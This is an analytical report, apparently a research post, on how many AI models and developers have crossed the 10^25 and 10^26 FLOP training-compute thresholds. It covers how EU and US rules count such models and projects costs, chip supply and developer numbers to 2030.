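Counting every named release would give a very different result, and both forecasts would look very accurate. Since August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta have released at least 22 versions of their larger models, including five in the Claude Opus 4 series. With the five earlier candidates, that makes at least 27 models that might be above 10^26 FLOP, compared with central forecasts of 24 and 30.

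Epoch AI's forecast covers distinct training runs, though, so updates don't count. It also leaves out models without a compute estimate. By that definition the current count is 3, well below even the conservative scenario's 10, but this mostly reflects how little developers now disclose, so it isn't a fair test of the forecast. Epoch AI assumed that the share of notable models with compute estimates would rise, but among the leading closed models it has collapsed.

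#### Which assumptions were wrong

Kumar and Manning came closer than Epoch AI on the size of the largest run. The simplified version of their model predicts 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026, while Epoch AI's median path reaches 3.5 × 10^27 in mid-2026. Astra, the largest run for which there is any direct evidence, probably used between 4 × 10^26 and 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

The hardware for a larger run exists. Epoch AI's median path needed a cluster with a useful speed of 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s by mid-2026. Astra's 100,000 GPUs give about 1.0 × 10^20 at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, but Colossus 2 would give 5.9 × 10^20. Companies have built clusters about as large as Epoch AI expected, or larger, but as far as outsiders can tell, none has devoted a whole cluster to a single run for 100 days.

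Epoch AI did better on the number of models near the frontier. It expected seven models in 2026 within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run was about 10^27 FLOP, those are the models above 10^26, and the table has seven candidates from 2026, of which four or five probably qualify. With the right largest run, Epoch AI's method would therefore have predicted about 7 new models above 10^26 that year instead of 20. Kumar and Manning's formula gives 14 if the same run used 16% of the year's training compute, their middle value. It would give four or five only if the share were about 50%, the top of their range. In 2024, by contrast, many developers were close to the frontier and the largest run's share was at most 12%.

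The two years had opposite results, which suggests that this share varies more than either forecast allowed for, perhaps depending on whether the leaders are waiting or pulling ahead. Reusing existing base models probably also lowered the 2026 count. OpenAI released GPT-5 and four numbered successors before it scaled up pretraining again with GPT-5.5. There was little pressure to scale up sooner while post-training was producing large gains. Transformer pointed out that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

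Epoch AI's narrower prediction about GPT-6 has held up well. In its 2025 analysis of GPT-5, it wrote that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. OpenAI describes Astra as its largest run ever, which supports the prediction, and *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nvidia's chief executive says there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would pass 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

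## How many models the legal thresholds catch, 2023 to 2026

When the United States first used 10^26 FLOP in a rule, no released model was above it. About four were above 10^25 when the European Union chose that threshold. By December 2026, roughly 8 models were above 10^26 and 45 to 60 were above 10^25. The number of models each law covers can be quite different from these counts, because each law defines "model" and "training" in its own way.

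| Rule | Level (FLOP) | Introduced | Models above it then | Models above it later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order on AI | 10^26 | October 2023 | 0 | 0 when President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Agreed December 2023 | 4 | 45 to 60 in December 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | January 2025 | 0 | About 2 when the government withdrew it in May 2025 |
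| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed September 2025 | About 3 | About 8 in December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025 | About 4 | About 8 in December 2026 |

The counts for the two state laws give uncertain models the same partial weights as the December 2026 count.

### The American rules

President Biden's executive order required developers to tell the federal government about any model above 10^26 FLOP that they were training or planning to train. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers released no models above 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force, but it probably applied to at least two that were in training in 2024, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

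The AI Diffusion Framework restricted the export of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the government withdrew it just before companies had to comply.

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a model like GPT-5.5 might pass 10^26 FLOP only because its post-training is included. But the law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and probably only four or five companies have trained a model above 10^26, all with revenue well over that amount. Whether 8 or 14 models pass the threshold therefore makes little difference to how many companies the law affects.

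### How a model enters the EU's count

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore classifies it as general-purpose AI with systemic risk. Its provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

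Models enter the legal count earlier than they enter Epoch AI's, which uses release dates. A provider should estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. For GPT-4, this would have happened most of a year before release.

The Commission also counts some compute that outsiders can't see. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a separate reward model don't count. The training of a larger model used for distillation doesn't count either, so Google would not have to add Gemini 1.5 Pro's training compute to that of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

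Providers' estimates only need to be accurate to within 30%, in the providers' own best judgement. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek reported that figure, it would be acceptable even if the true total were 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The 30% margin is still much smaller than the average error of estimates based on test scores, which is a factor of 2.2.

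Two other conditions remove models from the count:

- The model must be general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. A system that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is out at any size. Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 pass the rough test, which makes their inclusion more likely than it looked in April 2025, when Kumar and Manning called it unclear.
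- The provider must place the model on the EU market. Aramco's Metabrain, for example, counts only if someone supplies it there. Selling access over the internet is enough, and so is using a model internally for work that is essential to a service for others. A lab could therefore have a model in the legal count that it has never released. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts models developed and used only for scientific research.

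### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the provider bears the burden of proving that its model falls short of that standard. It can use test scores, including forecast scores for a model still in training. Its obligations continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the underlying risk.

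The European Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. It will also consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a model just over the threshold has a better chance of avoiding the classification. The developers of the eleven models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with estimates below 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have the strongest cases.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. DeepSeek V4 Pro would be an obvious candidate, since it scores about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

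### One base model and its variants

The EU has two rules for variants. When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission treats every later version as the same model, however much compute it adds. When another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

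Suppose company A trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and lets anyone download it. A third of that compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Company A then makes two more versions, and companies B, C and D each modify the downloaded model. Company D cannot work out how much compute A used.

| Release | Compute added (FLOP) | New under Epoch AI's rule | New under the EU's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's base model | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
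| A's chat version | 10^23 | No | No |
| A's reasoning version | 3 × 10^25 | No | No |
| B's version | 10^22 | No | No |
| C's version | 2.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| D's version | 4 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

C's reasoning version is a new model and A's is not, even though A's took more extra compute. D's version counts because D doesn't know the size of the original. If D had known the size, it could have used five times as much compute without becoming a provider.

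Few companies are likely to do what C did, because a third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $26 million at November 2026 rental prices. The Commission also expects few modifications to reach the limit for now.

For most real models, the EU's rule gives about the same result as a strict count of distinct training runs. That count was 28 to 30 for the mid-2025 list. Using this range for the EU assumes that all the models were on the EU market and that no provider successfully contested the presumption.

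### Two more years for older models

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. About 33 of the 45 to 60 models above 10^25 FLOP came out before the 2025 cutoff. The obligations now apply in full to only the other 12 to 27 or so. The lower end is more likely because it matches the number of models that outsiders can name.

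The European Commission applies the later deadline to an older model's "entire lifecycle". Combined with the rule on a provider's own versions, this could postpone the deadline for some recent releases. For example, if Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.8 on the same pretraining run as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, the newer version would also have until August 2027. A developer that starts a new pretraining run gets no extra time.

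Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to confirm which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning. For companies that have released many versions of a few base models, confirming which versions are covered could be the most important part of the count to get right.

### What the AI Office knows

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should have much better data than Epoch AI, because each notification must give the training compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The obligation to notify began on 2 August 2025. Companies that were already training or planning a model for later release had two weeks to notify, so the first figures were due by mid-August.

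Little of this is public. The office has received information from providers since 2025 and held regular compliance talks with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which does not give the number of notifications. Most of the relevant companies have also signed a voluntary code of practice. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names no models. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a public list of models with systemic risk. Even without compute figures, such a list would show which of the unmeasured models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are above 10^25 FLOP, at least for those on the EU market.

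The Commission's powers to enforce the rules took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

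The requests don't show how many such providers there are. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that more than 30 companies received a request. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, this figure refers to questions about copyright, which any general-purpose model can raise. We know of only about 14 developers that have probably passed 10^25 FLOP. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety, but she didn't name them. She said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them.

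According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, which is one of the facts an outsider would need to count the models that the legal thresholds catch.

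### The dispute over 10^25

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Governments and experts began pressing it to do so before the obligations applied. Bertuzzi (July 2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

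In October the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, published six studies on how to classify models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists their subjects as including training compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, how many people a model reaches, and ways to identify high-impact capabilities. These subjects suggest that the Commission was looking for measures to use alongside compute, not only a higher compute threshold. The guidelines also leave room for other measures, since they describe compute as an imperfect measure of ability.

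LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports from the same internal document that the criteria for designating individual models had become a lower priority. A review doesn't oblige the Commission to change anything, and in April it had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

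That April article also says that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. That forecast now looks too high for released models, since developers released only about 12 to 27 more in the 17 months to December 2026. It could still be right for notifications, which include models in training.

### Keeping, raising or moving the threshold

The choice makes a large difference to how many companies the EU has to supervise.

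| Threshold | Level (FLOP) | Models above it, December 2026 | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 10^25 | 45 to 60 | About 14 |
| Raised tenfold | 10^26 | About 8 | 4 or 5 |
| A tenth of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^25 | About 10 | 4 or 5 |
| A tenth of GPT-6 Astra, on the middle estimate | 8.6 × 10^25 | About 8 | 4 or 5 |

The figure of about 10 adds GPT-5 and a few models with estimates close to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

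With a fixed threshold, a developer can calculate its training compute and know its obligations before paying for the training run. Fixed thresholds also suit the view that danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. If a model could help someone build a weapon in 2023, it can still do so after better models come out.

The same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, so a fixed threshold increasingly misses capable models below it, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also catches old models that are now far from the frontier. The EU's legal definition compares a model with the most advanced ones available. As those improve, providers will have a good case against the presumption that their models meet the definition for more of the models above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has to decide each case individually and hear the provider before rejecting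 it.

Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would roughly restore the situation of December 2023, when the largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had been trained with five times the threshold. Grok 4 was trained with five times 10^26 FLOP. The change would also exempt every known European and Chinese developer. If the threshold were raised only to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, both of Mistral AI's models on the mid-2025 list would fall below it, along with at least 11 others.

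Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have excluded GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would probably also exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three months behind the best closed models. The Commission could designate such models individually, but it has made the criteria for doing so a lower priority. The higher threshold would also soon become outdated if the compute used in the largest training runs went back to growing fivefold a year.

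A frontier-relative threshold would not need to be raised repeatedly, and it would keep the number of new models above it fairly steady, at 14 to 16 a year in Kumar and Manning's forecast. It also fits the Act's definition best. However, one company's release could change the obligations of all the others. Grok-3, for example, would have lifted the threshold above every 2024 model with a compute estimate, even though those models would not have become any safer.

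Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run also requires knowing how much compute that run used. Estimates for GPT-6 Astra vary so much that a tenth of its compute could be close to today's threshold or well above 10^26. The AI Office could use the figures that providers report, but publishing an exact threshold would reveal the leading company's training compute, because anyone could multiply the threshold by ten.

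A rounded threshold that the Commission revised once a year would solve most of these problems. Developers would know the figure before they started training, the leading company's total would stay reasonably private, and the Commission already has the power to make these revisions. The Commission would still need the designation criteria for efficient models like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which no compute threshold near the frontier would catch.

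## To 2030: how many developers could cross

About 14 developers have probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, up from 12 in mid-2025, and four or five have trained one above 10^26. Runs of both sizes should get much cheaper by 2030, and the world already has far more chips than these runs need. But only three developers have joined the 10^25 group since the end of 2024, so something other than a chip shortage must be preventing others from joining.

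### The cost of a run

At November 2026 rental prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $205 million. Magic, a small developer of coding models, recently spent about $4 million on a run with roughly five times GPT-3's compute, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). At that slightly higher price per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $25 million.

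Epoch AI previously estimated that chip performance per dollar improves by about 37% a year. It now estimates 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, so 37% is a cautious figure. The table starts from the rental prices and applies both rates.

| End of year | 10^25 at 37% | 10^25 at 49% | 10^26 at 37% | 10^26 at 49% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $20 million | $20 million | $205 million | $205 million |
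| 2027 | $15 million | $14 million | $150 million | $138 million |
| 2028 | $11 million | $9 million | $109 million | $92 million |
| 2029 | $8 million | $6 million | $80 million | $62 million |
| 2030 | $6 million | $4 million | $58 million | $42 million |

The real path won't be this smooth. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

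Both rates also describe purchase prices, but most small developers rent, and the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 but rented for 3.2 times as much in late November, so the newer chip cost more per FLOP to rent. If demand keeps rents this high, a run to 10^26 could still cost a developer that rents $200 million in 2030.

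Owners pay much less. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the up-front cost is spread over five years and the data centre has as many H100-equivalents per gigawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, an H100-hour costs about $1.06. A run to 10^26 FLOP would then cost about $74 million, provided the owner can keep the chips in use the rest of the time.

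### Who can afford one

A developer needs a budget several times the cost of its final run. Final runs accounted for about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and 23% at MiniMax. The next table applies those shares and the 37% rate to a developer that trains one such model a year.

| Run | Year | Final run | R&D compute budget | Who could pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
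| 10^25 | 2026 | $20 million | $90–205 million | Well-funded AI start-ups, large companies, some governments |
| 10^25 | 2030 | $6 million | $25–60 million | Many start-ups, mid-sized companies, national research centres |
| 10^26 | 2026 | $205 million | $0.9–2 billion | The largest technology companies and a few AI companies |
| 10^26 | 2030 | $58 million | $250–580 million | AI companies with several hundred million dollars a year for compute, large governments |

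Anthropic is a useful benchmark for the last row. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, its first model estimated to have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training. A company with the same budget in 2030 could plausibly train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

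Money stopped being the obstacle to 10^26 runs for the top companies some time ago. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to rent the chips for a 10^26 run every two days. Money is still a serious obstacle for Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies together bring in only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

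A developer already at 10^25 FLOP could reach 10^26 fairly easily. It would need ten times the compute. Better chips would supply a factor of 3.5 to 4.9 over four years, and the training budget would have to grow by 19% to 30% a year to cover the rest.

### Chip supply

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform this much arithmetic in a year:

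20 million chips × (3.16 × 10^7) seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP

That is enough for 2,500 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 25,000 runs of 10^25. Developers have probably released about eight models above 10^26 in total.

Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the chips were operational at the end of 2025, which lowers the figure to between 1,500 and 2,000 runs. But the calculation uses 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed. Developers who train in 8-bit could therefore complete up to twice as many runs.

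The supply of AI compute has also grown since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which may be too high because some of those sites were unfinished.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It describes this as growth in the world's capacity, but the trend doesn't measure the installed stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports that quarterly sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests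 they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Growth of 2.5 times a year can't last until 2030. It would reach about 2 billion H100-equivalents, which would need more than 500 gigawatts even if power per unit of compute kept falling as fast as it did at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025. The 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected for 2030 could power about 400 million, which is still enough for roughly 50,000 training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year.

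### Who has the chips

Five American labs use a large part of the supply. The medians come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
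| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the operational total. The remaining 6 to 10 million could in principle have supported more than 200 simultaneous 100-day runs to 10^26 FLOP, each using 29,000 H100-equivalents. In practice those chips are used to recommend videos, serve cloud customers and run other people's models.

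China has received about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A 10% share of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, enough for 250 training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. Smuggled chips would add to this, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024.

China also has at least one site big enough to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in four weeks at 40% utilisation. So the apparent lack of a Chinese model above 10^26 is probably due more to budgets and competing uses than to a shortage of chips in one place.

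### Getting hold of a cluster

A 100-day run to 10^26 FLOP needs about 2% of the largest data centre's capacity. In August 2024 the largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since. The 60 or so large sites in Liang's report average 200,000 H100-equivalents each.

The difficulty for small developers is getting a contract. Five cloud and internet companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, and small developers have to bid against customers who rent whole data centres. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A start-up that wants 29,000 connected chips for three months is a minor customer, and a provider may prefer a customer that will stay for years.

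A 10^25 FLOP training run needs 2,900 H100s, or about 1,150 B200s. Many more providers can supply a cluster of that size than one large enough for 10^26 FLOP, so access is a much bigger obstacle at the higher threshold.

### Inference and experiments

The developers with the most chips also have the most users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Most of the research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs.

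Inference is likely to take a growing share of compute. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Bogaart and colleagues put demand growth at about tenfold a year and supply growth at three- to fourfold, but note that the two are hard to compare directly. Demand can't grow faster than supply for long, so the gap will lead to higher prices, rationing or less compute for training.

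The need for chips to serve customers won't keep OpenAI or Anthropic below 10^26 FLOP, because a run of that size takes only a tiny part of their compute. It could stop a company like Moonshot AI, which had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026 and would lose revenue for every chip it moved to a long training run.

### Data

Training text becomes scarce at 10^26 FLOP. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach that level, which is more than Llama 3.1 405B has, and would be expensive to run. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 167 trillion tokens. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates the total stock of high-quality training data at 300 trillion tokens, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032.

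A developer short of data can always pass 10^26 FLOP by repeating the data it has, since repeats count towards training compute. It can also generate synthetic text or use more compute for reinforcement learning. A lack of data is therefore more likely to make a 10^26 run less useful than to prevent it, and the loss is greatest for developers that can't afford to buy or generate good data.

### Training from scratch

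Anyone can now download a model about three months behind the best closed ones. A company with $20 million could train its own model to 10^25 FLOP and probably end up with something worse, or it could spend the money on further training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Further training usually makes more commercial sense, but it doesn't add to the count of distinct training runs.

Some developers will still want to train their own base model. A government may not want to depend on a foreign model, a company may need control over the training data, and a lab with a new architecture has to train its own. Aramco's Metabrain may be an early example of the first two motives. But these reasons are narrower than those in early 2024, when nobody could download a model of GPT-4's quality and a developer had to train one to own it.

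### Efficiency could raise or lower the count

Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Longterm Wiki summarises Epoch AI's estimate as a doubling of efficiency every 6 to 12 months. At that rate, efficiency would increase by a factor of 16 to 256 over four years, so matching a 2026 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take between 4 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2030. A developer that only wants to match that model would stay far below both levels and spend at most about $1.3 million, even at today's prices for renting compute.

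Magic already claims a much larger gain. The company says its method is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models, and that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. It compared the models on how well they predict text left out of training. The claimed saving over DeepSeek's model is 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics problems. Over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the claimed saving on mathematics is only 15-fold.

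Magic reported these results itself, on tests it assembled partly from its own code. Fireworks, an outside company, checked the open models' scores but not Magic's. Predicting text well also differs from doing useful work, and Magic gave less priority to subjects such as local news. A large gain in code and mathematics is believable, but a fiftyfold gain is too much to assume for other developers.

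Magic's plans also show why efficiency doesn't necessarily keep developers below the levels. Its largest run took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company says it will keep scaling. Another tenfold increase would take it past 10^25 and cost about $40 million at the price it paid before. At a larger scale, OpenAI similarly used less compute for GPT-5 and then more than ever for GPT-6 Astra. Developers competing to build the best model will probably spend what they save through efficiency on larger runs, while those who only need a good enough model will keep the money.

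### How many developers by 2030

The rate at which developers have first passed 10^25 FLOP gives a rough guide. Three did so in 2023, eight in 2024, and three in 2025 and 2026 together. Eleven developers had passed 10^25 within 22 months of GPT-4, but only four or five had passed 10^26 within 22 months of Grok-3.

For 10^25 FLOP, the table starts from 14 developers and applies each of three rates. For 10^26 FLOP, it starts from four or five developers and applies half of each rate. The resulting ranges are the author's own calculations, not a published forecast.

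| New developers a year at 10^25 | Basis | Above 10^25, end of 2028 | Above 10^25, end of 2030 | Above 10^26, end of 2028 | Above 10^26, end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2025 and 2026 | 17 | 20 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 3.5 | Average since 2023 | 21 | 28 | 8 | 11 or 12 |
| 8 | 2024 | 30 | 46 | 12 or 13 | 20 or 21 |

The fastest rate is unlikely to return, because developers in 2024 were catching up with a frontier that had stopped advancing, and there were few suitable models they could download instead of training their own. But the slowest rate probably underestimates the effect of falling costs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 3% short of 10^25 FLOP, and Amazon may already be above that threshold. A reasonable range for the end of 2030 is 20 to 30 developers above 10^25 FLOP and 8 to 15 above 10^26.

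With so few developers, each would have to train many models for the 2025 forecasts to come true. In the middle row, an average of about seven developers would be above 10^26 FLOP between 2027 and 2029. To reach Epoch AI's median of 235 models by the end of 2029, each would have to release about 11 new models a year, all trained from scratch. To match Kumar and Manning's path, each would have to release about five a year. In 2026, the developers above 10^26 FLOP released roughly one each.
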